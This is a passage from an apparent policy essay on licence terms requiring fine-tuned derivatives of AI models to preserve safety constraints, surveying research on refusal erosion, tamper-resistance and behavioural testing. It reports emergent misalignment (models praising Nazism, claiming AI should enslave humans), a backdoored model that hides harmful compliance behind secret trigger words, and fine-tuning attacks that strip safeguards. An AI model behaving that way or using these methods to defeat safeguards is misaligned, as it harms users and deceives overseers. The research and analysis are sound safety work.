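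It is still unclear why harmless data does this. In 2023 Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful might work against its tendency to refuse. The probe results count against the simplest form of forgetting, in which the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The second explanation fits the contrast between kinds of data, since general instructions reward a model for starting to help at once, while mathematics problems reward it for getting the answer right. This explanation is plausible, but no one has shown that it is the cause.

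The study has limits. It used other language models to judge whether answers complied, and no human checked the results. The datasets were all in English, and the largest model had 32 billion weights, far fewer than the largest open-weight models have.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions. Jan Betley and others first reported this in February 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws and no explanation. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave violent advice in reply to innocent questions, praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions, 20%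 of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. With the later GPT-4.1, the share was about 50%.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is different from the loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad change. Emergent misalignment also appeared in a base model that had never had safety training, so it cannot be only the loss of that training. A licence that defined its ethical constraints as a list of refusals would not cover it, because a model could refuse every request on the list and still volunteer dangerous advice.

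The model did not become broadly misaligned when users in the training examples had asked for the same flawed code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues think the difference lies in the intent that the examples imply. Other researchers have produced broad misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and answers that exploit loopholes in a task.

It is hard to measure how often this misalignment occurs, since many studies rely on a small set of questions and one overall score. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and excluded items on the same subject as the training. Models with nearly the same overall score misbehaved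 in very different ways. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning on a sensitive subject is not enough to produce the effect. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the role of chance is unknown.

Researchers disagree about why training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly on others. According to work that *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises, different fine-tunes converge on a shared internal representation of general misalignment, because a general change in behaviour fits the training examples more easily and stably than a change limited to writing code.

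A licensee may have no practical way to foresee the problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made one model misaligned, had it generate number sequences, and removed every number with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned.

### Intent and foresight

These experiments describe three situations that a licence may want to treat differently:

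- Deliberate removal: a licensee trains the model in order to make it answer what it used to refuse.
- Foreseeable weakening: a licensee trains the model for another purpose, when published evidence shows that its refusals are likely to suffer.
- Unforeseen side effect: a licensee trains the model for another purpose and has no good reason to expect that its ethical constraints will change.

It may not be possible to tell from the finished weights whether safety behaviour was removed deliberately or by accident. A large loss of refusals is poor evidence of intent. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples gave Llama-2-7b-Chat a harmfulness rate of 50% in 2023, while fine-tuning on harmless instructions gave the newer Llama 3.1 8B a compliance rate as high as 84% in 2026. The tests differ, but the ranges clearly overlap. How much the weights changed is also poor evidence, since ordinary mathematics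 training can change a billion of them.

Harmful and harmless training data also leave similar traces inside the model. Cao and colleagues cite earlier studies of harmful fine-tuning in which the model's recognition of harmful requests also survived, and the change again appeared just before the answer. As the previous section described, tools that compare two models can sometimes reveal the subject of the training, which might distinguish a model trained on crime from one trained on mathematics. They would be less useful for identifying a licensee who deliberately chose harmless-looking data because it weakens refusals, a tactic that Qi and colleagues anticipated in 2023.

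A model that has been deliberately tampered with can also seem safe. In another 2023 experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with three secret words. Its harmfulness rate was 4% on the ordinary test and 63% with the words added. An inspector who didn't know the words would have judged this model far safer than many that had lost refusals by accident.

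Evidence of intent therefore has to come mostly from outside the weights. It could include the training data, the licensee's internal messages, the description they published with the model, and any tests they ran before release.

Whether a licensee could have foreseen the loss of safety behaviour depends on what they could have known at the time. Before October 2023, a small company might reasonably have assumed that harmless training left refusals alone. In January 2024, Henderson and colleagues recommended that developers warn their customers about the risk, and gave the example of a company that fine-tunes a model for a school app without realising that this also removes safety measures. A company that did this today by training on general instructions could hardly claim to be surprised, because such training weakened refusals in nearly all of Cao's runs. Someone who had trained OLMo-2-13B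 on mathematics before Cao's study came out would have a much better excuse.

The preservation clause in the first section reads, "You will not remove, disable or weaken any safeguard in the Model." Read literally, "weaken" covers all three situations, including that of a careful licensee whose training run happens to weaken a safeguard. Adding "knowingly" would excuse that licensee, but it would also excuse one who deliberately avoided finding out. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a licence could instead require a fine-tuned model to pass the original developer's safety checks before release. This would cover accidental losses without treating them as tampering. A company that had seen its model fail the checks could also no longer release it and describe the loss as unforeseen.

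## Whether a constraint can be made to survive retraining

Tamper resistance is how much further training or editing a safeguard can withstand. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make them harder to remove. The most durable safeguards so far keep dangerous knowledge out of a model in the first place, but this works for only some kinds of ethical constraint.

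### Stating a budget

Readers learn almost nothing from the claim that a safeguard is "tamper-resistant" unless they also know how much time, what tools and what skill the attacker is assumed to have. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that burglary ratings for safes include these details. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

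One way to write the equivalent for a model is:

B = the smallest cost(a) among the attacks a in A for which harm(a) ≥ h and ability(a) ≥ k

Here A is the set of attacks the testers tried, and the cost can be in training steps, tokens or money. The threshold h is the level of harmful behaviour that counts as failure, and k is the general ability the model must still have afterwards. The condition on ability matters because careless tampering can leave a model that agrees to help with harmful requests but may not be much use. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) made Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as harmful as possible without this condition, and the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 59% to 18%.

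Because B is a minimum, it can only fall or stay the same as testers add attacks to A. A published budget is therefore an upper limit on the real one, and a narrow range of tests makes a safeguard look stronger than it is. Averaging results across attacks can also overstate a safeguard's strength. Suppose 26 of 28 attacks leave a model scoring 25% on a four-choice exam about weapons, the score expected from guessing, and the other two raise its score to 65%. The average is about 28%, but an attacker needs only one of the two that work.

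*TamperTest*, another testing framework, tracks a model throughout fine-tuning, because tests run only before and after can miss how the safeguard fails.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called TAR, which rehearses the attack during training. For dangerous knowledge it works like this:

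1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which scrambles its internal activity when it reads text on the dangerous subject. This safeguard need not be durable.
2. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back.
3. The training program measures how well the safeguard held in the attacked copy, then shifts the original weights so that the attack would do worse.
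4. The program also shifts the weights to limit the damage to everything else the model knows.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat 750 times, with varying attacks.

In symbols, the program looks for weights θ that minimise:

λ₁ × (average over attacks of L_safety(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × L_ability(θ)

Each L is a penalty, and the two λs set how much each one counts. TAR applies the safety penalty to attack(θ), the weights after the attacker has retrained them, whereas ordinary safety training would apply it to θ itself.

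The choice of penalty mattered. When the researchers rewarded a high error rate for the attacker, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. Penalising confident predictions instead, so that the attacked model spread its guesses over many possible next words, thwarted the simulated attacker throughout.

They tested TAR on Meta's Llama 3 8B, using up to 26 fine-tuning attacks and a four-choice exam on weapons-related knowledge. The table compares TAR with LLMU, the best of the four other methods they tried. The figures after attacks are averages.

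| Subject | No safeguard | LLMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 percentage points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 64% of the time against the TAR model and 73% against the ordinary one. Since most trained ethical constraints are refusals, this weaker result is more relevant to most licences.

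### How the defence held up

An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 training steps, while the current version claims hundreds. Qi and colleagues tested the earlier claim on the biosecurity model that TAR's developers had released. They reran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. In the reruns, each attack raised the model's exam score above 60% at least once, close to the unprotected model's score. The original figures fell within the range of the reruns, so they were accurate, but they gave little idea of what an attacker could achieve by trying again.

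Small changes to the training settings made the attacks more reliable. One type of fine-tuning had largely broken the safeguard even in the original tests, but it accounted for only two of the 28 attacks, so it barely affected the average.

The most damaging finding was that training the model on text unrelated to weapons largely restored its weapons score. That text could not have taught the model about weapons, so TAR must have hidden the knowledge without removing it. Another defence, RepNoise, failed in a similar way after training on 100 harmless examples.

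The side effects were also worse than they had appeared in the first tests. The TAR model's score on school mathematics fell from 74% to 5%, and it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". It also answered harmful requests on other subjects more often, and its harmfulness rate on one test rose from 4% to 19%.

Hossain and colleagues have since tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. They counted only attacks that left a model with at least 90% of its general-knowledge score. Every model failed against at least one attack, with a worst score above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its general-knowledge score before any attack was 18%, against about 45% for the undefended model. Most of the models had eight billion weights or fewer, though early tests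 on two larger models (32 billion and 70 billion) gave similar results.

Some defences did better against a much weaker attack that used brief training and little harmful data. One of them, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but only got a Llama model's score down to 0.41. Qi and colleagues consider such limited protection worth having because it could stop harmless fine-tuning from breaking a safeguard. Under an ethical continuity requirement, this would spare some careful licensees an accidental breach.

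### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place. Their filter searches every document in the training data for words on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contain too few of these words to need a second look. A small classifier reads the rest and discards those that seem to concern dangerous biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document flagged by the word search, about 8% of the main collection.

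The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered data. They had to revise the standard test of the models' knowledge because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. On a version without a list of choices to compare, the models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on scientific text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those added defences.

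The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost of 10,000 steps at only about $200. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, since the research dataset they used and its exam cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset might be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how good the data would have to be.

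Supplying the missing information in the prompt is easier than retraining the model. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered questions about biological threats well. An added defence prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the passage could also read it, which limits how much the model adds. On a complex task, a model trained on the subject might still be far more helpful than one that has to look everything up. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

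Two newer studies suggest that this approach can be improved. Both use medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data, whereas earlier filters had removed whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was so poor at predicting medical text that an unfiltered model could have matched it with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about 1/30.

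Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and used some of the discarded documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text they had to train the model on before it matched an unfiltered one. A model with a billion weights needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in their smallest model to 20 in this one.

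Even the higher figure is only about one ten-thousandth of the model's original training, and far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies' figures are hardly comparable, though, because *Deep Ignorance* tested how well larger models answer exam questions on a different subject, while the other study measured how well a model predicts medical papers. A licence that required "resistance to a million tokens of training" would be meaningless unless it specified the test.

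Filtering also depends on finding the dangerous documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats labelling as filtering's main weakness and describes an alternative that confines the unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights before release. It cites work in which this succeeded even when only half of the harmful examples had labels.

### Missing willingness and missing ability

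A model trained to refuse requests on a subject still has the ability to answer them, so a little retraining can remove the refusal. If material on that subject was filtered out of the training data, the model lacks that ability, and an attacker has to teach it the subject.

A developer can use both token filtering and refusal training. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This counts against the worry that a model has to know a subject well to decline to discuss it.

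Filtering training data so that a model never learns an ability suits constraints on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering does not suit what they call propensities, such as toxicity, attempted compliance with harmful requests or following a set of principles, because these need no precise knowledge. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Casper and colleagues reach a similar view in their review. They add that filtering seems to fail for narrow scientific topics, and that its value is uncertain where harmful and useful abilities overlap, as in attacking and defending computers.

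A developer cannot make a model honest by removing its ability to lie. A model that knows Paris is the capital of France can also say that Lyon is. Removing every lie from the training data would not change this, and would probably make the model worse at recognising deception. Fairness has the same problem. A model that can rank loan applicants by income can also rank them by postcode, and so indirectly by ethnicity. It discriminates using ordinary abilities that it needs for the job, so removing them would make it useless.

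A term that requires constraints to be preserved also fits badly when the constraint is a gap in the model's knowledge. Such a constraint is lost when the model learns the missing material, so the term would have to forbid teaching it. A hospital that trained a filtered model on virology to help its own doctors could break the term. On a strict reading, so could a hospital that only connected the model to a medical library.

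### Assuming the safeguard will go

OpenAI instead tested gpt-oss on the assumption that somebody would remove the model's refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes a hypothetical attacker who has expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI altered gpt-oss as this attacker would and compared the result with other models. In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal test except one, where it led by a point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High" risk. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already performed about as well as the released gpt-oss. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

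The method avoids any claim about durability, but it probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not retrain the rival open-weight models. A larger problem is that each release can raise the baseline for the next, so if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, many small increases in danger can add up to a large one. The result also holds only for the attacks and tools of 2025, while the weights stay in circulation.

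The study also suggests that filtering can have little effect. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a comparable model without the cut. Halving a subject's share of the data, though, is a much weaker measure than trying to remove it.

### What developers release

Tamper-resistant safeguards seem to be confined almost entirely to research. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025, and for several image and video generators. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only gpt-oss came with tampering tests. Six of the ten language model reports mentioned selecting training data for safety. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have taken measures they did not report.

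The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared eight large developers in November 2025. Seven had released the weights of at least one model, and the comparison lists each of them as having "No tamper-resistant safeguards". The eighth, Anthropic, keeps its weights protected. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously test what their models can do once safeguards are removed. Both surveys cover models from 2025, and the stronger results of 2026 come from research models with fewer than two billion weights.

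### Who bears the duty

A preservation term therefore usually requires licensees to keep a constraint that the developer did not make durable. This hardly matters when a licensee removes the constraint deliberately, because someone who agreed to keep it cannot use the fact that it was easy to remove as an excuse.

Accidental loss is different because the developer chose how to build the safeguard, has the original test results and can find out which kinds of ordinary training weaken it. A small company that fine-tunes the model for customer service may have none of these advantages. A term that makes the company answer for any weakening shifts responsibility from the developer, which knew about the flaw, to a company that did not create it.

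A fairer term would put duties on both the developer and the licensee. The developer would state which attacks the safeguard withstood, what resources those attacks used and which test was run, and would supply that test with the original model's scores. The licensee would run the test before release. Qi and colleagues already ask researchers to do part of this by stating which modifications a defence is meant to withstand.

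A developer may have a legal duty to guard against harm, regardless of the licence terms. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, expects developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a developer could be liable if its model is easy to turn to critical harm. A preservation term is weak evidence of such a precaution, because the people most likely to do serious harm with a model are the least likely to obey its licence. Testing the model with its safeguards removed, and releasing it only if the results were tolerable, would be much stronger evidence.

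## What it means for a modified model to keep a constraint

A licensee who has to "keep" a constraint needs to know what the modified model must still have in common with the original. A licence could define this in at least four ways:

- Unchanged files: the files that hold the safeguard are the same as in the original release.
- Unchanged weights: the main model's weights are the same as in the original release.
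- Same behaviour: the modified model does about as well as the original on an agreed test.
- Equivalent safeguard: the licensee has replaced the old safeguard with one that protects as well.

Each criterion can pass a model that has lost its protection and fail one that hasn't.

| Criterion | A model it wrongly passes | A model it wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged files | An image generator that still has its checker on the disk but never runs it | An image generator with a checker that someone has updated to catch more abuse |
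| Unchanged weights | The original model with an add-on that makes it answer everything | A model that someone trained in mathematics and that refuses exactly as before |
| Same behaviour | A model that refuses every test request but answers once the user adds a secret phrase | A hospital model that answers doctors' questions about lethal doses, which the test counts as harmful |
| Equivalent safeguard | A model with a filter in place of its refusals, which the next user can switch off | A service that admits only licensed doctors in place of refusing, if the licence recognises only filters |

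The first two are quick to check, since a computer can compare two files in seconds. But a model can give different answers even when its weights haven't changed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested small models at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. With the same weights, the Llama models gave more harmful answers on average at the higher temperature, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Requiring unchanged weights would also rule out all fine-tuning, even when it is harmless.

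A licence that allows an equivalent safeguard gives the licensee more freedom. One NVIDIA licence, for example, accepts a "substantially similar" replacement. Someone still has to show by testing that the replacement protects as well as the original. The replacement can also deteriorate. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues report in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that separate safety classifiers can stop protecting when someone fine-tunes them on harmless data.

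### A worked test

Suppose a licence lets the refusal rate fall by at most five percentage points on a test of 500 harmful requests. The original model refuses 480 of them, or 96%, and the derivative refuses 455, or 91%. The measured fall is exactly five points, so the licensee seems to have barely complied.

But the 500 requests are only a sample of those that people might make, and a different 500 would have given a slightly different result. If p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and n is the number of requests, the usual 95% interval for the fall is:

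(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

This gives 5 ± 3 points, or about 2 to 8. The interval excludes zero, so the refusals have weakened. It also includes values above and below the five-point tolerance, so the test can't show whether the licensee exceeded it.

The result then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the licensee must show that the fall is within five points, the whole interval has to lie below five, which requires the derivative to refuse at least 469 requests. If the licensor must show a breach, the whole interval has to lie above five, which happens only if the derivative refuses 438 or fewer. If the licence doesn't assign the burden of proof, any result from 439 to 468 is open to dispute.

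A larger test would narrow the interval, but getting it to one point either way would take about 4,600 requests. Comparing the two models' answers request by request would narrow it with fewer. If the derivative answered 25 requests that the original refused, and the two otherwise agreed, the interval would shrink to about 3 to 7 points, which still includes five.

Chance also affects the answers. Fraser and colleagues put the same 440 harmful requests to the same model five times, and the scores varied enough that one lucky run could have changed a researcher's conclusion. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable grading can make fair comparisons impossible. A licence would therefore have to specify the requests, the temperature, the system prompt and the number of runs.

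### Drift along a chain

People often build derivatives from other derivatives. Suppose a licence allows each model to refuse up to five percentage points fewer of the test requests than its parent. If the original model refuses 96% and ten developers in turn each lower the rate by four points, all ten models pass, but the last one refuses only 56% of the requests.

The test therefore has to compare each derivative with the original. The first derivative, at 92%, would pass, and the second, at 88%, would fail. This is a little hard on the second developer, who did no more damage than the first but started with only one point of the allowance left. Anyone who publishes a derivative should have to publish its score too, so that the next developer knows how much of the allowance is left before starting.

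A developer could try to repair the model at each step. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods of restoring refusals after fine-tuning but left open whether the repairs survive repeated fine-tuning.

### What the test requests leave out

The choice of requests can affect compliance more than the choice of model. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that five open-weight models complied with 14.7% of requests about trafficking and 85.7% of those about surveillance. The topic accounted for 36% of the variation in compliance, and the model for 15%.

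Whether a modified model seems safer or more dangerous than the original can also depend on which requests are used to test it. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on school mathematics. The fine-tuned model gave fewer harmful answers than the original on one set of requests and more on another. Seth and colleagues had a similar result with a clinical assistant whose refusals they had partly repaired. It refused 92% of requests on one standard test, where the original refused 96%, and 72% on another, where the original refused 87%. If a drop of up to five percentage points were allowed, the assistant would pass the first test and fail the second.

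A general test may also miss the harm that matters most in the licensee's field. Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general tests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, within the tolerance. On adversarial questions about fair lending, the share of answers that used a characteristic such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67% to 96%. Refusals of these questions fell from 8.3% to zero, but that may be a drop of only two refusals, since the percentages fit a test of 24 questions. The original model already justified decisions this way in most of its answers, so a duty to preserve its behaviour would have protected borrowers very little.

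Retraining can also weaken a constraint in one language without clearly changing it in another. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, trained a small multilingual model on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic grader flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before this training and 17.9% after it. The English rate showed no clear change. The Korean rate rose about as much when the training data contained no Korean. A licensee who tested only in English, or only in the languages used for training, could have missed this.

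### Errors in grading

Testers usually have another model grade the answers, because reading them all takes too long. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, checked one such grader against people on 500 answers. The grader flagged as unsafe 43 answers that people considered safe, and missed three that they considered unsafe. It therefore overcounted unsafe answers by 40, or eight percentage points, which is more than the tolerance in the worked example. In all 43 cases, the tested model had refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger.

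Such errors cancel in a comparison only if they affect both models equally, and Nikkumbh and colleagues found evidence that they don't always do so. Their grader also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the Korean answers to harmless requests after the model was fine-tuned, so it was probably reacting in part to a change in style. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read the answers without knowing which model had written them. All three confirmed that the model had become less safe, but the rise they found was only about 40% to 75% of the grader's. An author who also read the answers blind detected no clear rise.

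Style can also mislead a grader in the other direction. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of answers could make a grader miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones.

Nonsensical answers can also distort safety tests. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, it began to answer safety questions with single letters. The grader judged many of these letters unsafe, and the model's measured harmfulness rose from 27% to 49%. If a licence relied on such a test, a model that had become useless at conversation would look as if somebody had removed its safeguards.

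A grader can also refuse to score an answer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian Portuguese model, reports that its grader, Claude, declined to score two of the six safety questions, regardless of how the tested model answered. A licence has to specify how to count such cases.

### Refusing too much, and training to the test

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures both refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. Even that can miss erratic behaviour. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that most tests of harmless requests judge each one separately, although a small rewording can turn an acceptance into a refusal.

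In one of Seth and colleagues' comparisons, training on computer code cut a small Llama model's average refusal rate on harmful requests from 78% to 14%, and a repair then raised it to 99%. Because the average excludes harmless requests, it doesn't show whether the repaired model has become too cautious. Seth and colleagues warn against treating a high refusal rate as certification.

A licensee who has the test can also train the model on it, and the score would then be little evidence of how the model handles other requests. Very little data may be enough to change the score. Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed copies of 47 of the original model's refusals into the harmless training data, which reduced the damage in Korean but made the model refuse more harmless requests. They kept those examples separate from the test, but a less careful licensee might not.

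Keeping the test secret would prevent this, but licensees couldn't check their own work. A reasonable compromise is to publish half the requests and have an independent tester keep the rest secret. That test still wouldn't catch a model built to deceive, such as one from 2023 that refused requests until the user added three secret words.

### A medical model and a research copy

The hospital toxicologist from the first section wants a model that discusses lethal doses. Suppose that 30 of the 500 test requests concern such doses, that the original model refused all 30, and that the hospital's model answers them but otherwise behaves as before. Its refusal rate falls by six points, and it fails the test. If the test had contained only 20 such requests, the rate would have fallen by four points and the same model would have passed. An overall score shouldn't decide this case, so the licence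 could score each topic separately and let medical users depart from the original model's behaviour on named topics.

Exempting medical models altogether would be a mistake. When Seth and colleagues trained a model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, it began explaining how to make illegal drugs, and its refusals on one test fell from 87% to 57.5%. But medical training has no consistent effect on safety. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), only seven of 14 medical models broke safety rules less often than their general-purpose counterparts. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and they often improved on some safety tests while getting worse on others.

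Some medical harms, such as biased judgments about patients, have nothing to do with refusals, so a refusal test would not measure them. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical version of a Qwen model gave biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, compared with six of 40 for the original model. The sample is small enough that chance could explain the gap.

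Someone who wants to build a detector for tampered models may need a copy without refusals, and that copy fails all four criteria. Seth and colleagues are publishing models with weakened refusals for this kind of research. Their licence forbids commercial exploitation and uses that degrade the safety behaviour of deployed models, but it leaves room for experiments. An ethical continuity requirement could likewise apply only when someone deploys a model or passes it on. A toxicologist could then delete refusals in a private experiment, but researchers who want to share their copies would need a separate exemption, and anyone can misuse a copy once it is public.

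### Merged models and models trained on outputs

The models combined in a merge may have different constraints. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes merging a model trained to refuse with one trained to classify harmful content. Every merged model kept the refusals but largely lost the ability to classify, apparently because refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as classification training. These merged models would have passed a refusal test despite largely losing the other safeguard. The same paper cites earlier work in which merging one misaligned model with several safe ones made the result less safe.

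The simplest rule is that a merged model must pass the test for each parent whose licence requires one. Under this rule, nobody could lawfully release a merged model that can't pass every required test. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends several kinds of safety test for merged models regardless of licence.

Distillation, which means training a new "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers, is a harder case because the student may contain none of the teacher's weights or files. Comparing them would then be pointless, but a behavioural test still works. Two papers give reasons to run one. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks can erode refusals that the student already had. In *Imprinting* (2026), students learned from teachers' correct answers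 to ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions. The student of a teacher that accepted harm then accepted risks to people, while the student of a cautious teacher chose the safer option.

A test of whether a modified model keeps a constraint has to include ambiguous instructions as well as plainly forbidden requests. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes student models that mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions but became more destructive when their instructions were ambiguous, though nothing in their training data showed the problem.

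A licence can define derivative works to include models distilled from the licensed one, whether or not the law would. *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes a draft clause that does this. One participant thought the clause might bind people who had downloaded the model and its licence, but would not bind those who had only collected the model's answers from a website, because they had never agreed to anything. The participant also doubted that the clause would deter many people, since proving that one model is a distillation of another is expensive.

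### Constraints that were missing or biased

A base model, which has had no safety training, has few or no refusals to preserve. If it refuses 15 of the 500 test requests, or 3%, a derivative that refuses none is still within five percentage points of it. Developers often publish a base model alongside the chatbot they made from it. A licensee who doesn't want the chatbot's refusals can start from the base model and train it to be helpful, without having removed anything.

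A licence could close this gap by setting a minimum refusal rate for any chatbot that a licensee offers to the public. This may be sensible, but it goes beyond keeping existing constraints because it requires the licensee to add one.

The original constraint may also have been wrong. For example, a model might refuse harmless questions more often in Swahili than in English. A licensee who corrected this would make the model fairer but also less like the original. The tolerance for harmless requests should therefore limit only increases in refusals, so that a licensee can always reduce them.

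Bias in the test is a worse problem. Suppose the original model refuses to give ordinary relationship advice to gay couples, and its developer has listed those questions as harmful. A modified model that answers them would fail the test. Someone must be able to correct the list, but they could also use that power to weaken the safeguard. An independent committee that publishes its reasons would probably be safer than leaving the decision to either party to the licence.

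### A term that a licence could use

The behavioural criterion is the only one of the four that is workable for constraints in the weights, provided the modified model is compared with the original. A clause might read: "Before You deploy a Derivative or give it to anyone, You will run the Test in Schedule A. On each topic, the Derivative's refusal rate must be no more than five points below the Original's." The schedule would have to contain the test requests in each relevant language, the original's scores, the settings, the grading method, the permitted exceptions and a separate limit on refusing harmless requests. It would also specify who bears the burden of proof.

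A licence could let a company that runs the model on its own servers use an equivalent safeguard, such as a filter, in place of the original constraint. The model would then be tested with the filter on. If the company released the weights, the model would have to be tested with the filter off, because the next user might not run the filter.

Spreading 500 requests over ten topics would leave 50 per topic, and the interval in the worked example would widen to nearly ten points either way. Restoring it to three points would take 500 requests per topic, or 5,000 in all. A person who spent a minute on each of the derivative's answers would need about 83 hours for each language. Checking a sample of the automatic grades would take less time but leave more room for dispute.

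Compliance may also make the model worse at its task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested a fine-tuning method meant to preserve safety, and it lowered their smallest Llama model's score on science questions from 55% to at most 47%. On the same task, it made one of the Qwen models less accurate and less safe.

A test also limits what the developer can enforce. A licensee whose model passes has kept the promise, even if the model later helps with a crime that the test did not cover. Only a use restriction would then apply, and it would bind the user only if the user had accepted the licence.

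## How current model licences word the requirement

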